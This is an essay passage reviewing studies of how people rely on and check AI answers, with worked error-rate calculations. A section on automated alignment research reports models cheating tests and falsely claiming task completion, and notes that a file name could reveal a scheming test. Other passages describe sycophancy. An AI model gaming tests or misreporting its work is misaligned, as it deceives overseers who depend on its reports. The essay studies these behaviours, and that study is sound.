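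The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones the puzzles are designed to elicit, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many participants who typed in the chatbot's wrong answer had probably thought of it already. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because access to the chatbot and the timing of its errors were assigned at random. But that drop is an average over everyone with access, including people who didn't use the chatbot. In the second experiment, participants who had no time limit and consulted the chatbot at least twice scored 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong.

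Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and found that when people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 19.7% of the time, and replaced it with another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count following the wrong answer as cognitive surrender, but they infer how people were thinking from the answers people typed. Someone who worked on a puzzle for two minutes, reached the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot had given the same answer would count as having surrendered.

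### Deadlines, money and temperament

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. When they had to solve a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of them got it right, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. Shaw and Nave had expected the deadline to push people towards the chatbot, but participants with a deadline consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, slightly less often than those without one (53.9%). The deadline mainly made people less able to correct the chatbot's mistakes. In the pooled data, people under time pressure replaced a wrong answer with the right one only 6.2% of the time. But when the chatbot was right, frequent users with a deadline scored 71.3%, well above what people scored alone with no deadline.

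In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Pay and feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

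People who said they trusted AI used the chatbot more and followed more of its errors. Those who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow its errors in the first experiment and in the pooled data. In the second experiment, test scores did not predict who would follow the chatbot, and frequent users scored about the same as people who rarely used it. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat less affected by whether the chatbot was right or wrong. These correlations do not show that lowering someone's trust would make that person more accurate.

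### The break-even point

Shaw and Nave do not work out how accurate the chatbot would have to be to leave its users no worse off, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which it is right, and suppose that people go on consulting and accepting it at the same rates whatever *p* is. Their accuracy with the chatbot then equals their accuracy alone when

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 45.8

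which gives *p* = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%. A chatbot that was wrong on almost two-thirds of these puzzles would have left accuracy unchanged. The one in the experiment was right about half the time, so participants with access averaged about 51% and did better than people working alone.

The result depends heavily on how well people do without help, as the third experiment shows.

| | Right without chatbot | Right when chatbot was right | Right when chatbot was wrong | Break-even accuracy of chatbot |
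|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers but improved their performance without the chatbot even more, so the chatbot had to be right more often to be worth using. An expert who rarely makes mistakes alone would need a much more accurate chatbot. Like the accuracy formula, this calculation gives all errors equal weight.

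These numbers fit Shaw and Nave's view that surrender need not be irrational, for example when people assess risks or draw conclusions from large amounts of data. But most of their participants could not find out how accurate the chatbot was, and would presumably have treated one that was right 20% of the time in much the same way.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer when they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this the main outcome of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

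The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. Deferring to AI is often sensible, so if the advice had been good, a fall in "I don't know" answers might only have shown people using a reliable tool well. The questions were about visual details, which the model tended to make up. Such details are rarely described in online text, a major source of training data for language models. Some leading models of 2026 often answered the same questions correctly, so the results don't measure how accurate AI is in general.

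In the first two experiments, participants could choose to ask the AI about each question. The next two also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither paid nor deducted anything for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results.

| Share of questions left unanswered | Without AI | With AI |
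|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Experiment 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Experiment 2 also asked people how confident they were in each answer. This may have encouraged guessing, which would explain the experiment's low figures. With no money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Yet across the experiments without payment, people with AI got only 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it.

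Money made participants more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. The effect of money was modest with or without AI, and far too small to offset the effect of AI.

When money was at stake in the third experiment, people with AI left 8% of questions unanswered, got 16% right and got 76% wrong. Under the payment rule, a participant with those rates would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would lose about 3 cents, and anyone who wrote "I don't know" six times would lose nothing.

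Participants almost stopped answering "I don't know", and Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the AI's advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know this. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to be right, and a person used to getting good answers from chatbots could reasonably think so. Someone who looks up a date in an encyclopaedia also stops saying "I don't know", and nobody would blame her if the encyclopaedia had a misprint.

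The fall in right answers is harder to excuse, as people with the AI got far fewer right than people without it. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. This is unusual, because people generally give other people's advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. No one has tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare with an AI that is usually right.

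### When people turn against an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of the opposite problem, in which people refused help from a statistical model that predicted more accurately than they did. In most of the studies, participants played an admissions officer and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business-school students had done. A model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw results for 15 students, which showed them the model's errors, their own or both, while others saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for the next ten students.

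People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both the model's results and the human forecaster's were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though it had done better in 83% of cases. The pattern held when participants predicted how many airline passengers left from each US state, a task on which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

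Seeing the model make mistakes reduced people's confidence in it in every study that tested this, but seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes reduced confidence in the human in only one study out of four. Participants believed that the model was worse than people at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

Participants in the largest study had also expected too much of the model. Before seeing any results, they thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about two. Someone who expects a machine to be nearly perfect will see an ordinary error as a sign that it is broken.

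Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. This would explain much of the difference between their results and those of the chatbot experiments, where participants who got no feedback had no direct way to learn that the AI had been wrong. The group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment that did get feedback rejected wrong answers about twice as often. The two lines of research also measured different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster before seeing its next prediction, whereas a chatbot user sees each answer before deciding whether to accept it. A person might refuse to rely on a model's next prediction but still accept an answer that looks right.

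*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Together with the aversion studies, this suggests that people trust a new system a good deal at first and lose that trust when they see its mistakes.

### Errors on easy tasks

Language models sometimes fail at things that people find easy. In a study at Microsoft Research, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether such failures are especially off-putting. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest ones or the most complex.

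Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. If it drew the diagram correctly, they won 50 cents. The price was drawn at random, and a person who bid 25 cents would pay that price and use the tool only if the price was 25 cents or less. This gave people a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

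These bids depended only weakly on the tool's record. Someone who expected the same success rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. By this standard, participants were most cautious about the tool that had done best. But they had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability to do so.

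People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But errors on easy diagrams slightly lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

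Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors as long as they can see the pattern. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the failures were grouped at one end. The experiment measured what people would pay to use a tool, so it doesn't show whether they would notice if the tool gave them a wrong diagram.

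### From puzzles to ordinary use

All of the chatbot experiments above made errors common. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, on the kind of reasoning puzzles that models now rarely get wrong. Frequent errors are easier to study, but people may respond quite differently when only one answer in fifty is wrong. Skitka's cockpit aid, which failed in twelve of 100 events, was closer to what people encounter in practice.

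The experiments also lasted only one short session. An accountant who has used the same AI assistant for a year has had time to learn where it fails, or to stop looking for errors. How people handle a puzzle worth 20 cents cannot show how she would handle a client's tax return. She can look things up, whereas Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether the people who rejected the AI's advice had checked it elsewhere.

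In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people respond to false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Almost all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. If a traveller suspects that a chatbot has the baggage allowance wrong but has no time to check, a study that measures only reliance will record the same result as for a traveller who never doubted it. A quicker way to check would help the first traveller, but the second needs a reason to doubt the answer.

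Outside the laboratory, people usually consult a chatbot to get something done, and judging its accuracy is at most a side task. The way an answer is presented may also make it more convincing. One experiment in the review found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. The name of a company or hospital above the chat window might also increase reliance, but Blanchard and colleagues found very little research on this.

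Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, and the airline argued before a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer who gets an answer on an airline's own site has little reason to check it against the site's other pages.

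## Why checking fails to catch errors

People who doubt an answer often check it, and some people review a system's answers for a living. A doctor reads a drafted message before it goes to the patient, and an accountant goes over the figures that the software has filled in. Checking removes some of the system's errors and leaves the rest. If *e* is again the system's error rate and *d* the reviewer's catch rate, then

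errors that remain = e × (1 − d)

The reviewer may also spoil some right answers, which adds (1 − e) × f to the total.

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on the reviewer, how often the system errs, what its errors look like and how much effort each check takes. That share can therefore fall when the system improves.

### What a better system leaves behind

Suppose a firm uses software to fill in customs forms, and an employee reviews them. The software gets 10% of the forms wrong and she catches 70% of those, so 3% of forms go out wrong. A new version gets only 2% wrong. If she catches only 20% of those because errors are now rare, 1.6% of forms still go out wrong.

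| | Old version | New version, same catch rate | New version, lower catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Forms that go out wrong | 3% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Errors the reviewer finds, as a share of all forms | 7% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The software makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the number of wrong forms the firm sends out falls only by about half. A smaller upgrade could even increase that number. If the new version got 4% of forms wrong and the firm caught only 20% of those, 3.2% of forms would go out wrong, slightly more than before.

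The employee knows only about the errors she finds, which have dropped from 70 per thousand forms to 4. Errors therefore seem to her about seventeen times rarer, when they are really five times rarer, and she may check even less as a result.

A catch rate of 20% does not necessarily indicate carelessness, since physicians have not done much better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

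### Looking for something rare

Psychologists have studied how well people spot rare things by asking them to search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one picture in ten contains one.

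Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine why people miss rare targets. When targets became rare, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, so they more readily answered "nothing there". Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed.

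The same thing can happen to someone reviewing forms. Suppose she objects to a form when her suspicion of it passes a threshold, and that her suspicion follows a bell curve and is on average two standard deviations higher for wrong forms than for right ones. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and needless objections equally, her best threshold depends on how common errors are.

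| Share of forms that are wrong | Errors caught at the best threshold | Right forms she objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |

She can tell wrong forms from right ones equally well in both rows. When errors are rare, faint suspicions are usually false alarms, so it makes sense to ignore more of them unless a missed error is much worse than a needless objection. If it were 49 times worse and 2% of forms were wrong, she would catch 84% of the errors at her best threshold, but she would also object to 16% of the right forms.

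Training does not seem to stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Telling people after every picture whether they were right made the effect stronger, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Most people who review AI output get no such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how many errors they miss. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories became more willing to report a category as it became rarer.

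The true effect may also be smaller than the average, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. All the participants were searching pictures, which is different from looking for a false clause in a contract. Still, a reviewer who expects to find nothing has the same reason to let a doubtful clause pass. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that attention matters too.

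### AI help that leads to fewer corrections

Reviewers can also correct fewer errors when errors are common, if their help comes from the kind of system they are reviewing. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items came from tasks related to overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

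Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items.

In another condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason, and then chose their own answer. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share of all items on which people could have corrected it fell from about 12.7% to 7.1%, or from roughly 500 items to 280.

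| Share of all items | Without help | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group right, Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Group right, Sonnet right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Group right in total | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The help led people to agree with more of the model's right answers and repeat more of its wrong ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An employer who looked only at that number would miss the problem. People are useful as a check on a model largely because they make different mistakes. With the help, even someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would have been right only 72.4% of the time.

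People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was on the list of candidates. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another. People's accuracy on unsafe plans also fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

Shi and colleagues do not present these differences as effects of the help. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. On some tasks, the comparison model could search the web, but the model giving help could not. The pattern was similar with a second form of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions. Accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, although overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. The study also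 cannot show what happens when errors are rare, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that models often got wrong.

### The price of a check

Even a reviewer who could find every error may have good reason not to look for them all. A check is worth making when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

e × d × loss from a wrong answer > price of the check

Suppose a system gets 2% of the figures in a report wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each wrong figure would cost the firm £2,000. The check saves an average of £20 per figure (0.02 × 0.5 × £2,000), so checking each figure is worth ten minutes of an employee's time but probably not an hour. If the employee also replaced 1% of the correct figures with wrong ones, her mistakes would cost an average of £19.60 per figure (0.98 × 0.01 × £2,000), and the check would be almost worthless.

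The catch rate depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long that should be. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but costs ten hours if nobody finds it. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. One more minute of checking finds about a fifth of the errors that are still there, so it is worth spending as long as

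e × (1 − d) × 590 / 5 > 1

The reviewer should stop when the remaining error rate, e × (1 − d), has fallen to 5/590, or about 0.85%, regardless of how many errors the system started with.

| System's error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better system saves the reviewer time but does not make the finished work more accurate until the system is good enough to need no checking. As the system improves, the reviewer sensibly spends less time checking, so she catches a smaller share of the errors. The number of errors left in the finished work stays exactly constant only if errors are equally hard to find throughout the check.

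The reviewer also has to know the error rate, which is hard when she sees only the errors she catches. The employee checking customs forms found errors in 0.4% of them, although 2% were wrong. Given the costs in Lijo's example, she would conclude that the forms no longer needed checking, and all the faulty ones would go out. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate was below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 forms thoroughly and find no errors.

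Lijo tested the effect of such misplaced trust by having a language model check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. The prompt stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, and few people at work have those numbers. The experiment shows that a mistaken belief about the error rate can be enough to let errors through a review, but it doesn't show how far people would behave in the same way.

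### Invented citations

Court filings are a useful test of the price explanation because invented cases are cheap to catch. Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, but anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, which will catch nearly all of them. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends two minutes on each of the twenty citations in a brief, so the check costs $200. If an invented case would cost her $2,500, checking pays when the chance that the brief contains one is above 8%.

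The chance of an error can be substantial. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools produced false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools look up real documents before they answer. Newer tools may do better, but the error rate would have to fall a long way before it made sense to skip checking.

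Some lawyers still don't check what AI gives them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill AI.

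The count has tripled in under ten months, but it is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases they removed before filing. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented cases. Many of the people in the database represented themselves and may not have known where to look up a case. But the database also includes prosecutors and judges, and in April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

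Several lawyers can handle a filing without any of them catching its errors, as a case from November 2026 shows. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute. When a lawyer has an hour before a deadline, forty minutes of checking takes up most of the remaining time, a much greater burden than the usual hourly fee would suggest.

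Time pressure may also help explain why the problem is concentrated in small practices. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases and found that the law firms involved were overwhelmingly solo or small practices, where lawyers have fewer colleagues to share the checking. The analysis does not show how often lawyers at large firms make the same mistake and catch it in time.

When someone skips a check, other people often have to deal with the errors. In a New York case, opposing lawyers had to uncover the false citations. The judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and later, in October 2026, ordered the lawyer responsible to pay the opposing lawyers nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. At that price, the $200 check would be worth paying for if about one brief in 200 contained an invented case. But a lawyer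 who expects never to be caught, or who has never doubted the chatbot, does not make that calculation. The price of checking explains some missed errors, but not why people skip a check this cheap, unless they also underestimate the risk.

Other errors in filings take more work to find. Charlotin's database distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Someone can catch a false quotation by opening the decision and searching for the words, but has to read and understand the decision to catch a misrepresentation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by the blogger Markus Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that his filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200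 employees in the use of AI.

### Why the surviving errors look right

Checks that find invented cases but not misrepresented ones change the mix of errors that get through. Training can also change the mix of errors a model makes. Developers train models partly by having people rate or compare answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of what they prefer. This discourages errors that the raters notice, but an answer with an error they miss is rated as highly as a correct one, and may be rated higher if it reads better.

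Suppose a model makes obvious errors on 5% of questions and subtle ones on another 5%. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 5% | 0.5% |
| Subtle errors | 5% | 5% |
| Total error rate | 10% | 5.5% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 17% |
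| Errors that remain after review | 5% | 4.55% |

The model's error rate has almost halved, but the number of errors left after review has fallen by less than a tenth. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they catch a smaller share of the errors because the ones they were good at catching have mostly gone.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that human reviewers can fail to catch errors when AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. It predicts that training will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers may also be unprepared for mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent designing a test of whether a model is secretly plotting might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.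 Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.

Their paper argues for the effect but does not measure its size. The argument applies best to work that people can judge only by how convincing it seems. It applies less to a mathematical proof that a computer can check, because sounding plausible is not enough to pass the check. Automatic tests are a weaker safeguard because a model can learn to pass them without doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

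Errors can also become less obvious simply because models become more capable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as applying formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the problems, made subtler errors. In one case it used starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data the problem specified, so the numbers would have looked familiar to a physicist who knew the paper.

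An answer can also look right because it agrees with what the user already thinks. Models tend to give people the answers they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Training on people's ratings can encourage this, because people often rate agreement highly. If a landlord asks a chatbot to confirm that he can keep a tenant's deposit because of scuffed paint, and it does, nothing in the answer will prompt him to check the law. He would probably have tried to prove the chatbot wrong if it had disagreed.

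In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) cite research that found people tend not to check search results that confirm their beliefs. Their experiment tested whether a chatbot's friendly manner also makes people less likely to check its answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. With each question, people saw a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. The chatbot was warm and friendly to some people and neutral to others. Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

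People still accepted wrong answers, and those using the warm chatbot did so more often than those using the neutral one. But the warm chatbot did not adapt its answers to what people believed, so the study tested only tone, which is one part of sycophancy.

Whether participants checked an answer depended mainly on the person, for example on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Checking is efficient when people focus on the answers most likely to be wrong, and these participants mostly did not. Using ordinary web search did not predict higher accuracy. Consulting another AI system did, though this can miss errors that both systems make.

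Searching can strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online to assess false or misleading news articles became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. People who search using the wording of a false claim may find mainly pages that repeat it.

### Overruling a right answer

More suspicious reviewers would catch more errors, but they would also reject more right answers. When Chandra and colleagues first marked the answers of GPT-6 Astra, the best of their five agents, it seemed to have failed several problems. They looked again, consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

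The experts were specialists who had worked out the solutions to their own problems, and a typical problem would take such a specialist up to a day. If they had trusted their own results, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

Other physics tests have had the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. The original marking had rejected a model's answers to 98 questions. The auditors attributed 86 of these rejections to faults in the test, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. In a set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, 30 contained errors. After the auditors repaired or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on that set rose from 61% to 87%. The model's answer to a faulty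 question was not necessarily right, but markers who blamed the model for a rejected answer would usually have been wrong.

As a system becomes more accurate, the reviewer is more often the one who is wrong when they disagree. Suppose that, working alone, she would answer 85% of questions correctly, and that her mistakes are independent of the system's.

| System's error rate | Only the system is right | Only the reviewer is right | System's share of these cases |
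|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 8.5% | 61% |
| 2% | 14.7% | 1.7% | 90% |

When the system errs on 2% of questions, a reviewer who always trusts her own answer over the system's will be wrong in about nine out of ten disagreements. But if she always defers to the system, she will never correct its errors. Disagreement is still the best sign she has of where to look for mistakes. The physicists found their own mistakes by going back to the calculations after Astra disagreed with them. They could not have found a mistake this way if Astra had made it too, because its answer would have matched theirs.

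## When a second opinion shares the error

A traveller who doubts a chatbot's answer about visas may ask a second chatbot, or a friend. If the second chatbot learned from the same outdated web page, or the friend asked the first chatbot, she will hear the same wrong answer twice and feel surer of it. The value of a second opinion depends on how accurate it is and on how often it is wrong about the same questions as the first.

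### How often both are wrong

If two sources have error rates *a* and *b*, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on a fraction *ab* of the questions. Real sources usually fail together more often than that, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. The correlation between their errors, φ, measures how much more often. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both sources fail on exactly the same questions.

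To calculate φ, score each source 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. This equals the share of questions that both get wrong, minus *ab*, divided by √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives

both wrong = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose each source gets 35% of questions wrong. The table uses the two values of φ that Shi and colleagues measured, 0.41 for people paired with a model and 0.60 for two models.

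| | φ | Both wrong | Share of the first source's errors that the second gets right | Chance that an answer is right if both agree (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 0 | 12% | 65% | 78% |
| People and a model | 0.41 | 22% | 38% | 71% |
| Two models | 0.60 | 26% | 26% | 68% |

One model is right 65% of the time. When two models agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right 68% of the time, so their agreement is barely better evidence than one model's answer.

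Correlation makes a bigger difference when errors are rare. If two sources each get 2% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on one question in 2,500. With φ at 0.60, both would be wrong on about one in 82, about thirty times as often. Someone who multiplied the two error rates together would be assuming independence, and would overestimate the pair's reliability if the errors were correlated.

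A colleague who has consulted the same model is a weaker check than one who hasn't. In Shi and colleagues' data, φ works out to about 0.4 for groups who judged without help and about 0.6 for those who had seen the model's candidate answers. By this measure, the groups who had seen the answers were no more independent of the model than another model would be.

### Ten copies of one model

People often combine more than two opinions, for example by averaging several forecasts. Averaging *N* independent forecasts divides the variance of the error by *N*. If the errors are correlated, it divides the variance by a smaller number, the effective number of independent sources:

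effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of sources. Ten sources count as ten independent sources if ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1. As the number of sources, *N*, grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.70, even a million sources count as only about 1.43 independent ones.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They simulated a prediction market, in which participants buy shares that pay out if an answer is right, so the price reflects the group's estimate. Ten copies of the model traded on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The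 market got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got right alone. Markets with five, twenty and forty copies did about as well.

Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four families of small models from different developers, the correlation between models averaged 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. Letting copies of a model debate also seemed to help. A group of nine honest copies and one told to mislead scored 74.0%, but the score fell to 44.0% with one honest copy and nine misleading ones.

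Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to training on raters' preferences. In the larger version of Tulu 3, another open model, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and cut the error rate from about 32% to 22%. By the joint-error formula, the training made a second copy a worse check, since it would correctly answer only about a fifth of the questions the first copy got wrong, down from over a third. But because each copy made fewer errors, both would be wrong on about 18% of questions, down from about 20%.

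These models are small by 2026 standards, and the questions' focus on misconceptions may have raised the correlations. Misconceptions are widespread in the text that all such models learn from, so the models are likely to share errors on these questions.

### Different companies, same mistakes

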